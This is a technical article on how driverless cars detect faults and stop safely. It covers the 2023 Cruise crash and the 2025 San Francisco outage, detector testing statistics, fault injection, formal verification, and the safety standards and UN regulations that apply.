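For a car that cannot finish its trip, the manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition. SAE International's definition, as Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, quotes it, is a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Zheng and colleagues turn the idea into a condition on the whole manoeuvre. For a fault $\sigma$, there must be some finite time $K$ such that

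$$x_k \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe},\sigma} \;\text{ for } 0 \le k \le K, \qquad x_k \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{MRC},\sigma} \;\text{ for } k \ge K$$

The car must stay safe on the way to the stop, reach it, and remain there. The fault affects which stopping places the car can reach and which are safe. A car with weak steering can reach fewer places, and a place that is safe for a car with working hazard lights may not be safe for one without power.

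The fallbacks differ mostly in how much of the car they rely on.

| Fallback | What must still work | When it suits | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue slowly to a better place | Nearly everything | A spare part has failed and its twin works | A second fault on the way |
| Pull over | Steering, brakes and a view to the side | The fault is serious but the car can still steer and see | Crossing a lane or pavement edge with poor information |
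| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in lane | The car has lost its view, or has just hit something | A crash from behind, or a blocked road |

Hanselaar and colleagues note that stopping in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing is not safe. Pulling over takes longer, and the car has to keep working throughout. Lodder and colleagues simulated two ways for a car with no faults to reach the hard shoulder. Braking immediately took 8.2 seconds and 118 m. Leaving the lane before braking took 10.8 seconds and 191 m but disturbed the traffic less. The car behind needed 7.6 seconds to close the gap that opened in front of it, compared with 13.9 seconds when the car braked immediately.

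The recommendation is to leave the lane first if the shoulder is long enough. For a fault that is getting worse, such as an overheating steering motor, the extra 2.6 seconds may matter more than the gap in the traffic. In separate runs with the steering at half strength, the simulated car still followed its path to the shoulder almost exactly. This was an easy test because the controller used nearly the same equations as the simulated car.

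A car that has lost its view of the road can still stop in a controlled way. Zheng and colleagues describe a "blind safe stop", which Jonasson and others tested for a power failure that removes all outside positioning. The car estimates where it has gone using only its wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. The error grows with distance. If the estimated heading is 1 degree off, the car is 0.87 m to one side after 50 m, more than the 0.75 m available in a typical lane. The car should therefore stop quickly, even if that means stopping in its lane.

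### Choosing before the diagnosis is certain

According to Zheng and colleagues, most planning methods for internal faults wait for a diagnosis and then react, and many assume that it arrives instantly. Real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, so such a car may react late or switch back and forth between modes. For uncertainty about other drivers, planners more often use a different approach, which would also suit faults. The car prepares a separate continuation for each possibility, and all the continuations share the same beginning. For two possible diagnoses $a$ and $b$, the commands must satisfy

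$$u_k^{a} = u_k^{b} \quad \text{for all } k < \tau(a,b)$$

where $\tau(a,b)$ is the time at which the evidence will tell the two apart. Until then, the car may take only actions that leave a safe continuation under both diagnoses.

For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 50 m from a queue of stopped traffic, and its brakes may be healthy or may have lost 40% of their effect. With healthy brakes, it could wait until it is 23.3 m from the queue to brake fully, but with weak ones it would have to start at 35.8 m. The plans for the two cases can therefore be the same for the first 14.2 m, or 0.95 seconds. During that time the car can brake gently, which tests the brakes and gains some distance. If the test shows that they are healthy, the car can continue smoothly. If the test is still inconclusive when the car is 35.8 m from the queue, it has to brake fully as if the brakes were weak.

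Sometimes no action is good under every possible diagnosis, so the car has to weigh its options. Suppose one wheel's measured speed suddenly differs from the others. The most likely cause is a failed speed sensor, but something may be physically wrong with the wheel. The penalties below are invented for illustration.

| Reaction | Cost if the sensor has failed | Cost if something is wrong at the wheel |
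| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull over | 1 | 100 |
| Stop where it is | 5 | 10 |

If a sensor failure is 90% likely and a problem at the wheel 10% likely, pulling over has an expected loss of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.9$, and stopping has one of $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 5.5$. Stopping is better even though the harmless sensor failure is nine times as likely. Pulling over is better only when the chance of a problem at the wheel is below about 4%. A system that picks the most probable diagnosis and then looks up the matching reaction would wrongly pull over. The losses would be quite different on a railway crossing, so the table has to change with the surroundings.

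### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Koopman built the timeline from their reports, and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Times are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

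| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crossing against the signal. The Cruise car, with no one inside, keeps accelerating because it predicts that she will have left its lane. |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car stops tracking her consistently. |
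| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car is travelling at 18.4 mph. |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops. |
| 1.83 s | It begins to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion. |
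| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car starts to slow. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

Exponent found that the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. This is consistent with the distances involved, since stopping from 18.4 mph at 8 m/s² takes 4.2 m of the 6.6 m available, which leaves 0.28 seconds for any delay before braking. The software took 0.53 seconds to issue the braking command. Few human drivers would have reacted faster, but the Nissan had hit her in full view of the car's cameras more than two seconds earlier, and the car did not slow down in response.

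The software's worst decision was to pull over after the first stop. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it chose how to react to a collision based on the road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. It would often pull over, and otherwise stay where it was. In this crash, it classified a frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. Carrier Management (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car could have made an emergency stop in place instead.

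The misclassification began when, just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, according to passages from the Quinn Emanuel report in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, and so had little reason to move, but that it also failed to identify this.

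The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of another wrong diagnosis. One wheel was spinning against her leg at a different speed from the other wheels, and a diagnostic wrongly reported a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without this report, the software could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over. The degraded mode slowed the car gradually, taking three seconds to stop it. The wheel was the left rear according to The Autopian's extract and the left front according to Koopman. The front is more plausible because the car, a Chevrolet Bolt, has front-wheel drive.

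Exponent identified no hardware or software failure behind the crash. In ISO 21448 terms, the cause was a functional insufficiency. A conventional fault detector would have had no fault to find, and the one detector that did report a fault raised a false alarm.

The car nevertheless had evidence that someone might be underneath. It had tracked a pedestrian a few feet away until shortly before the impact, and had braked for something directly ahead. Running over her triggered the anti-lock brakes, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. None of these signals was conclusive, but together they raised the chance that a person was under the car far above the few per cent at which staying still becomes the better choice.

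### Remote assistance

Driverless taxis can call on remote assistance from staff in a control centre, who see the car's video and respond to its queries. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One of them had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps. They had no chance to prevent the movement, because the car set off again only 0.05 seconds after stopping. Koopman also finds no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did.

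Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until remote staff have assessed the scene. Koopman also suggests that Cruise's designers may have chosen otherwise because the company had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic. Pulling over within a fraction of a second keeps the road clear in most minor collisions, but the time saved matters little compared with the harm that moving can do in a serious one.

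Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 2 November 2023. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Most test programmes would not encounter an event this rare, but the rate is still unacceptable for a large fleet.

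By then California had suspended Cruise's permits. The regulator said Cruise had not told it about the dragging when they met the day after the crash. But Cruise's leadership knew about it by that morning, according to findings the company later published.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

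Requests for remote help can back up quickly during an outage. Suppose 20 remote operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive a minute and hardly any car waits. If an outage raises this to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait seven and a half minutes for an operator.

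The whole fleet shares remote assistance as a backup, and a company can run it with few staff because cars usually need help at different times. A power cut makes many cars need help at once, just as low sun makes two identical cameras fail together. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and would now give its cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. That should shorten the queue for help, but it also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers may behave unpredictably.

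How long a car should wait for a remote answer depends on what happens if none comes. After a collision, a car that gets no answer should stay where it is, since moving could be fatal. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it could wait 20 seconds and then treat the junction as a four-way stop, or turn onto another road and park if traffic makes that unworkable. Designers therefore need to give every request the car can send a time limit and a default action. They also need to test those defaults with the remote service overloaded or unreachable, because a large power cut may take down the mobile network as well.

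### The case for a minimum standard

The accepted definition of a minimal risk condition would have done little to prevent either event. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal, and that SAE International does not claim its document sets safety requirements. The Cruise car was stable and stopped at 1.78 seconds, and again at 8.8 seconds with a woman trapped beneath it. A Waymo car waiting in a junction may fall outside the definition because it has paused its trip instead of ending it. Zheng and colleagues find that the mathematical conditions in designs for stopping safely are rarely connected to the definitions regulators use.

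This is the argument for a minimum standard for what a stop must achieve. Koopman proposes requiring that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, be unambiguous before the car moves. The outage suggests also limiting how long a car that can still drive may block a junction or an emergency vehicle.

A car with failed steering has little choice about where it stops, so it may be unable to comply with a fixed list of forbidden places. A standard could instead rank stopping places and require the car to reach the best one that its remaining functions allow. The maker would then have to show which places the car can reach after each fault, at what speeds, and how long its steering and brakes will keep working.

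## Verifying that a detector works

Before a maker can show where a car can stop after a fault, it has to show that the car notices the fault. That involves three claims: the detector catches every hazardous fault in time, false alarms are rare enough, and the car reacts correctly. No test can establish "every", so engineers work with rates. If a fault occurs $\lambda$ times an hour, then

$$\text{hazards per hour} = \lambda\,(p_{\text{missed}} + p_{\text{late}} + p_{\text{wrong}})$$

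The three probabilities are the shares of faults that the detector misses, that it catches too late, and that it catches in time but the car handles wrongly. Suppose a steering motor fails once in 100,000 hours. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. To meet this target, the three shares must add up to less than 0.1%.

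### How many trials it takes

A detector that misses a share $p$ of faults catches $n$ independent faults in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that it misses less than $p$, engineers need enough successful trials to push this probability below 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Misses during the test | Trials to show under 1% missed | Trials to show under 0.1% missed |
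| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |

A detector has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. For a 90% chance, its true miss rate can be no higher than 0.035%.

Published tests are usually much smaller. Tsai and Hariri's monitor for faulty mission commands detected 59% of the faults in 108 simulated drives, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points.

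The calculation also covers only one type of fault in one set of conditions. Each combination needs its own test, because a good average can hide a group in which the detector does poorly. With 20 faults and 10 combinations of road, weather and speed, there are 200 groups, and 300 trials for each makes 60,000. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) allows 12 minutes for each run on a test rig, so one rig would need 500 days for the 1% limit and almost 14 years for 0.1%. Extra rigs would shorten the testing, but some groups would still pass by luck. If the detector missed exactly 1% of faults in every group, about 10 of the 200 would pass the test for the 1% limit.

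Trials also have to be independent. Suppose engineers run 30 scenarios 10 times each, changing only the sensor noise, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, so they can show at best that the detector misses less than about 5% of failures.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms, with hours of driving in place of trials. Showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without any, and showing fewer than one per million hours takes about 3 million. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day can collect 3 million hours in 300 days if the detector runs without its alarms having any effect. Strictly speaking, a new software version restarts the count, though engineers can replay recorded drives through the new version.

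### Making rare faults common

If steering faults occur once per 100,000 hours of driving, a fleet would have to drive 300 million hours to encounter 3,000 faults. Fault injection avoids the wait by causing faults deliberately. Engineers can change a value in the software, flip bits in the processor or unplug a sensor.

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* describes 5,640 simulated experiments on openpilot, with faults timed for moments when they would matter, such as when the car was closing in on a vehicle two or three seconds ahead. The fault took effect in 3,678 runs, and 35.8% of those led to a hazard (an unsafe gap, a needless stop or a car leaving its lane). In 30.5% of the hazards, the driver got no alert.

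When the researchers injected the same number of faults at random times, 29.0% led to a hazard, and 53.7% of those hazards came without an alert. The measured miss rate of the same alert system therefore ranged from 31% to 54% depending on the injection method, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without a description of the injected faults.

| Injected fault, chosen timing | Runs in which it took effect | Share leading to a hazard |
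| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong lane position from the vision software | 540 | 99.8% |
| Rain added to the image | 140 | 92.9% |
| Camera unavailable | 18 | 66.7% |
| Mud or snow on the lens | 140 | 51.4% |
| Random errors in the radar distance | 432 | 35.6% |
| Wrong steering angle | 190 | 31.1% |
| Wrong speed | 138 | 8.0% |
| Fog added to the image | 139 | 0% |

The image results for rain and fog should be treated with caution because they come from a replacement for Openpilot's vision software. The original was not public, so the researchers wrote their own software to find lane markings in recorded pictures.

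Random injection can also miss the dangerous cases altogether. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, made 5,000 random injections into driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu over several weeks, and none caused a hazard. They then built a program that looks for dangerous moments first. It calculates a safety margin

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

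where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each part of the driving system affects the others, predicts the margin after a given fault. The program selects faults that turn a positive margin into zero or less. In one case, another car cut in and reduced the margin from 20 m to 2 m. At that moment, raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 caused a crash.

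The program selected 561 faults in the Baidu system in under four hours, and 460 of them caused hazards when simulated. Jha and colleagues estimate that trying all 98,400 possible faults in a single scenario would have taken 615 days. The hazardous faults occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes, so most random injections test a detector in scenes where a missed fault is unlikely to cause a hazard.

The comparison makes the program look somewhat better than it is. The random injections included 2,400 bit flips in a graphics processor, where most errors have no effect, whereas the selected faults set an output directly to an extreme or wrong value. The program finds dangerous faults but can't measure how often they occur.

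*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) applies a similar search to a network's weights, finding the most damaging bits and flipping them at critical moments. Faults affecting acceleration led to a hazard in up to 60% of runs, in as little as 1.32 seconds. Drivers need an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, so an alert would usually come too late. Stray particles flip bits at random, however, so the 60% is closer to a worst case than to an expected rate.

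Yuan and Kurdahi used hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the driving software runs on its real onboard computer and drives through a simulated world. This exposes delays that an ordinary simulation leaves out. In the reference tests, they deleted some of the camera frames:

| Manoeuvre | Success with 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a car | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
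| Sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Losing 5% of frames has little effect when a vehicle is following another car but causes a quarter of overtaking attempts to fail. A detector with a single threshold for lost frames would therefore be too sensitive during following or too slow during overtaking. Bit flips did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception, probably because later stages can still correct a perception error.

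*FaultGene* uses a language model to write the tests, which cut the estimated preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. About 89% of the generated tests for the modular driving system ran successfully. But when 10% of frames were lost, overtaking succeeded 62% of the time in the generated tests and 55% in the hand-made ones. While building the training set, the program also strengthened faults that had no visible effect. The tests are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often the car would fail.

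Importance sampling can turn deliberately difficult tests into an estimate of real risk. Engineers make rare events common and give each result a weight $w$, its natural probability divided by its probability in the test:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}], \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a tyre bursts on one trip in 100,000, and engineers make it burst on half of 1,000 simulated trips. Each trip with a burst then has a weight of 0.00002. If 10 of those trips end in a crash, the estimated rate of such crashes is $10 \times 0.00002 / 1{,}000$, or two per 10 million trips.

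*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method for dangerous traffic and estimated that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashes about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The tests varied what other road users did. The method would also work for faults, but it needs a realistic frequency for each one. If tyres burst ten times as often as engineers assume, the estimated risk from bursts is ten times too low.

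### Injected faults and real ones

Injected faults are usually simpler than real ones. A test might delete each camera frame independently with a probability of 10%. At 10 frames a second, the chance of losing every frame in a given second is then one in 10 billion. A loose plug can also lose 10% of frames, but a full second at a time. A controller that copes with scattered missing frames may leave its lane during a one-second gap.

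Faults also have side effects. An overheating steering motor loses strength, and the heat may also make the nearby angle sensor drift. A test that only scales the motor command leaves the sensor accurate, which makes the fault easier to identify than it would be in a real vehicle.

The size of the injected errors also affects how well a detector does in testing. For speeds and positions, Jha and colleagues limited the error to doubling or halving the value, because the driving system might have noticed anything larger. That is sensible when looking for dangerous faults, but it excludes the faults that are easiest to detect. A detector would do worse on such a set than on real faults, and much better on a set of dead sensors.

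Possenti and colleagues found that most fault-injection tools cover one type of sensor, or at most cameras and lidar together, and they released an open-source toolkit that covers more. Combined faults are especially rare in public data.

The best way to check that injected faults are realistic is to compare them with real ones. Engineers can record the signals from worn parts that workshops replace, fit those parts to a test car and compare the results with the simulation. They can also cover a lens with real mud. If the detector scores real and simulated mud very differently, thousands of simulated trials provide little evidence that it works. A few dozen physical trials are too few to establish a 1% miss rate but enough to expose a simulation that is badly wrong.

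### Faults nobody has listed

Engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of, but they can reduce this problem by listing effects instead of causes. A steering motor can turn too little, turn too much, stick, respond late or turn the wrong way, whether the cause is a cracked magnet or a corroded wire. A detector that catches each effect at each level of severity will also catch many faults whose causes nobody foresaw.

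Another check is to withhold some faults from the detector's developers, as Lubiniecki did with the punctured tyre. The result estimates how well the detector handles unanticipated faults, provided that the withheld faults are about as unusual as the unanticipated ones it will meet in use.

Fleet records can also show how incomplete the list is. A standard estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

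$$P(\text{next fault is of a new type}) \approx \frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{faults seen in total}}$$

If a fleet has recorded 200 faults, and six types have each appeared only once, about 3% of future faults will be of a type nobody has recorded. Even a detector that caught every fault of a known type could miss up to 3% of future faults. The estimate includes only faults that someone noticed, so the true figure may be higher.

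### Specifying "unlike the training data"

For a stuck valve, engineers can state exactly what the detector must find. For an out-of-distribution detector they can't, because nobody can describe in advance every input unlike the training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when an algorithm can learn this task from familiar data alone. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is new, a detector $h$ has the risk

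$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

In the simplest case, $R^{\text{in}}$ is how often it flags familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ how often it accepts new ones. The task is learnable if, as training data grow, one algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk for every combination of familiar and new data under consideration. Fang and colleagues prove that this requires

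$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest achievable value, so one detector must do as well on both kinds of input as two specialised detectors would.

This condition can fail for black ice. Suppose the training data include images of wet asphalt that are identical to images of ice. The right-hand side is zero because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar images, and one that flags everything makes none on new images. The left-hand side is above zero because a single detector has to give identical images the same answer. If the class of possible changes includes cases like this, no algorithm can learn to detect every change in the class.

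The problem remains even if familiar and new images never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this under three assumptions:

- for every image, at least one of the available detectors would flag it
- some detectors can accept an unlimited number of different images
- the detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of images they can sort in every possible way

Ordinary neural networks generally meet the third assumption. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a stronger result that covers any detector, even when the amount of training data can vary from case to case. Any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many sources of images, so an image that falls between two training images could come from the same source as them or from a different one.

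Restricting the possible changes makes the task learnable again in some cases:

| Restriction | Learnable? |
| --- | --- |
| Only finitely many inputs exist, and none is both familiar and new | Yes, with a flexible enough detector |
| New inputs are at least a distance $\tau$ from familiar ones | Yes |
| No overlap, and either source has a smoothly varying density | Yes |
| No overlap, and the familiar inputs form a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, with two or more features |
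| As above, and the familiar inputs also have a probability density | Yes, but no amount of data is enough for every case |

The first row is from Fang and colleagues, and the others are from Garov and Chaudhuri. In the second and third rows, a fixed amount of data is enough for every case if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size.

The minimum distance allows a simple detector that accepts an input if a training example lies within $\tau$ of it and flags everything else. This detector never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the familiar region. However, it can need an enormous amount of data. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is about 0.1, two features give roughly 100 cells to fill, and 20 features give $10^{20}$. The first row is no more practical, because the number of possible one-megapixel colour images,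 though finite, has about 7 million digits.

These theorems mean that no detector is guaranteed to catch every possible change, though a good fog detector is still possible. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different algorithms for different situations. A maker can specify particular changes, such as fog that cuts visibility below 50 metres, and run 300 trials on each. Thick fog may well make images look very different from the training images, but black ice or a slightly misaligned camera doesn't, so the car has to detect those from its motion or by comparing sensors. Conformal thresholds don't guarantee detection either, because they limit false alarms, not missed changes.

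### Shared causes of failure

Multiplying the error rates of a controller and its detector is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose the controller overlooks one obstacle in 1,000 and the detector misses 1% of such errors. If the two are independent, one obstacle in 100,000 gets past both. Now suppose that 5% of the controller's errors have a cause, such as glare in a shared camera, that also blinds the detector:

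$$0.001 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01) \approx 0.00006$$

That is one obstacle in about 17,000. Improving the detector so that it misses only 0.1% of the other errors lowers the rate only to about one in 20,000, because the shared cause accounts for most of the remaining misses.

A second sensor helps only if the software gives its readings enough weight. Openpilot combined radar and camera estimates of the distance to the car ahead but relied mainly on the radar. Errors in the camera's distance estimate caused no hazards in 557 runs, and a correct camera estimate did little to prevent crashes when the radar was wrong.

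Nvidia's system, which Jha and colleagues tested, is a better example. It has a separate network that looks for free road surface, so the car could stay safe when the obstacle detector lost or misclassified an object. Baidu's system had no such network and was more vulnerable to these faults. But the researchers corrupted the obstacle detector's output rather than the camera image. If both networks use the same camera, mud on the lens could still affect both.

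Using different sensors, training data and development teams for the controller and the detector reduces shared errors but doesn't prove that the two fail independently. The direct test is to collect cases in which the controller fails and count how often the detector fails too. The 300 trials must then come from the controller's errors, which are scarce if the controller is good. Testing the detector on ordinary drives is easier but doesn't measure how often it fails when the controller does.

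### What formal methods can prove

A test samples cases, whereas a formal proof covers every case that its model contains. Model checking, the most mature method for cars, explores all the states that a piece of logic can reach. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* describes its use on the logic that switches a BMW between a main driving system and a backup. A typical requirement is

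$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{main system failed} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 200\,\text{ms}}\ \text{backup active}\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point within the stated time". Another requirement is that two operating modes are never active at once.

The logic consists of seven linked programs with 30 states in total and more than 6,000 combinations of those states. On an ordinary computer, checking 48 single faults took about three and a half hours, and checking 2,256 ordered pairs of faults took seven days. The checks revealed one flaw. Two modes could become active together if a communication line recovered at a particular moment. Random testing would have been unlikely to hit that moment.

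Three faults in a row would give 103,776 cases and take almost a year at the same pace. Faster computers help, but each further fault multiplies the number of cases by more than 40. The researchers stopped at two faults because ISO 26262 generally treats combinations of three or more as safe.

The proof also depends on assumptions that the detector must satisfy. In the model, a failed computer either reports its fault or falls silent, and the logic receives this information correctly. A camera program that confidently but wrongly reports an empty road would not trigger the switch. The model also assumes that no single cause can disable both systems.

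Other methods put bounds on a neural network's output. The simplest pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Most networks contain units that compute $\max(0, x)$, so take the small example

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method bounds $y$ between −1 and 2. But $y$ actually stays between 0 and 1, because the two terms rise together. If $y$ were a steering command with a limit of 1, the method would fail to prove that the network is safe, even though it is.

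An exact method treats each unit as either on or off, so 10 undecided units give 1,024 combinations and 100 give about $10^{30}$. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver, Reluplex, checked aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 such units. Later tools can handle networks with millions of weights, but usually only for tiny changes to a single image.

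A proof has to cover a precisely defined set of inputs, such as all images in which no pixel changes by more than 1%. Engineers also need guarantees for conditions such as a muddy lens, but they can't prove them in the same way because "every street scene through a muddy lens" is not a precise set.

Reachability analysis follows the whole control loop, calculating every state the vehicle could be in after each step. Because each step uses bounds that are slightly too wide, the errors can build up. If the calculated range grows by 5% a step, 1 cm of uncertainty becomes 1.6 cm after 10 steps and 1.3 metres after 100, which is too wide to show that the car stays in its lane.

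A simple backup is far easier to analyse than the network it replaces. If the backup only brakes, the analysis needs little more than the car's speed, the delay and the minimum braking strength assumed. The proof covers the backup and the switching rule, but testing still has to show that the obstacle detector works and that the brakes are at least as strong as assumed.

### What standards and law require

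ISO 26262, which gives the most specific numbers, measures a fault detector by its diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. The standard treats 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. For functions at its highest integrity level, ASIL D, at least 99% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware must come from faults that are harmless, detected or controlled.

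The percentage is weighted by how common each fault is. Suppose 95% of a sensor's failures are a loss of power, which the detector catches 99.9% of the time. Another 4.5% are a stuck reading, which it catches 99% of the time, and 0.5% are a slow drift, which it never catches. The coverage is

$$0.95 \times 99.9\% + 0.045 \times 99\% + 0.005 \times 0\% = 99.4\%$$

The detector meets the 99% target while missing every drift. That can be reasonable if drift is rare, but a single percentage doesn't show that the detector misses it. Coverage also includes only hardware faults, so the figure doesn't change if the network overlooks a pedestrian while its computer is working correctly.

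The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a third edition in 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence. The German standards body DIN lists a draft successor to the part on safety management in its project entry *Road vehicles*. The Serbian body ISS gives 14 October 2026 as the date for the ballot stage of another part in *ISO/DIS 26262-8* (2026). According to ISO's *WD 26262-7.2*, the new edition will exempt systems already under development when it appears, so cars could follow the 2018 rules for years afterwards.

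Three other documents cover what ISO 26262 leaves out:

- ISO 21448, on functional insufficiencies, asks developers to look for hazardous situations, including ones they don't yet know about, and to justify the remaining risk against targets that they set for themselves.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety-related AI in road vehicles, including wrong outputs from a network in which nothing is broken. It asks for evidence about training data and for monitoring after release.
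- UL 4600 covers fully autonomous products. It asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and lists topics the argument must address, including faults and how the vehicle responds to them.

None of the three documents sets a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar inputs. A fixed number would be hard to justify because nobody can specify the full set of such inputs. Without a minimum, though, two makers could both follow the documents and have detectors of very different quality.

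Liu and colleagues call all four documents inadequate for cars at Levels 4 and 5, because the documents focus on vehicle features and malfunctions and use fixed scenarios for assessment. They propose testing how the whole car behaves in traffic and estimating its crash rate, which would catch many errors that component tests miss. But their method evaluates cars whose parts work, so testing fault detection this way would require injecting faults.

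International law has moved towards safety cases too. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and demonstrate that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The rules also include a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs lists the regulation as No. 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

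The UN forum drew up a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Each country has to write it into national law before it is binding there. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, the regulation requires a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the draft relies on the safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

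An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires the system to check itself for failures at all times. Under a safety case, the maker must also argue that these checks are good enough, and the regulator must judge that argument. If a maker claims "99% detection", the regulator should ask which faults the maker injected, in what conditions, how many trials were independent, and how many alarms came in time.

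Investigators can later check those answers against data from the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final version of Regulation No. 185 included late changes to the rules on fallbacks and data recording. A recording of the raw sensor signals, the time of the alarm and the car's response would let investigators measure the detection delay after a real fault. The public reports on Waymo's three lost wheels contain none of this data.
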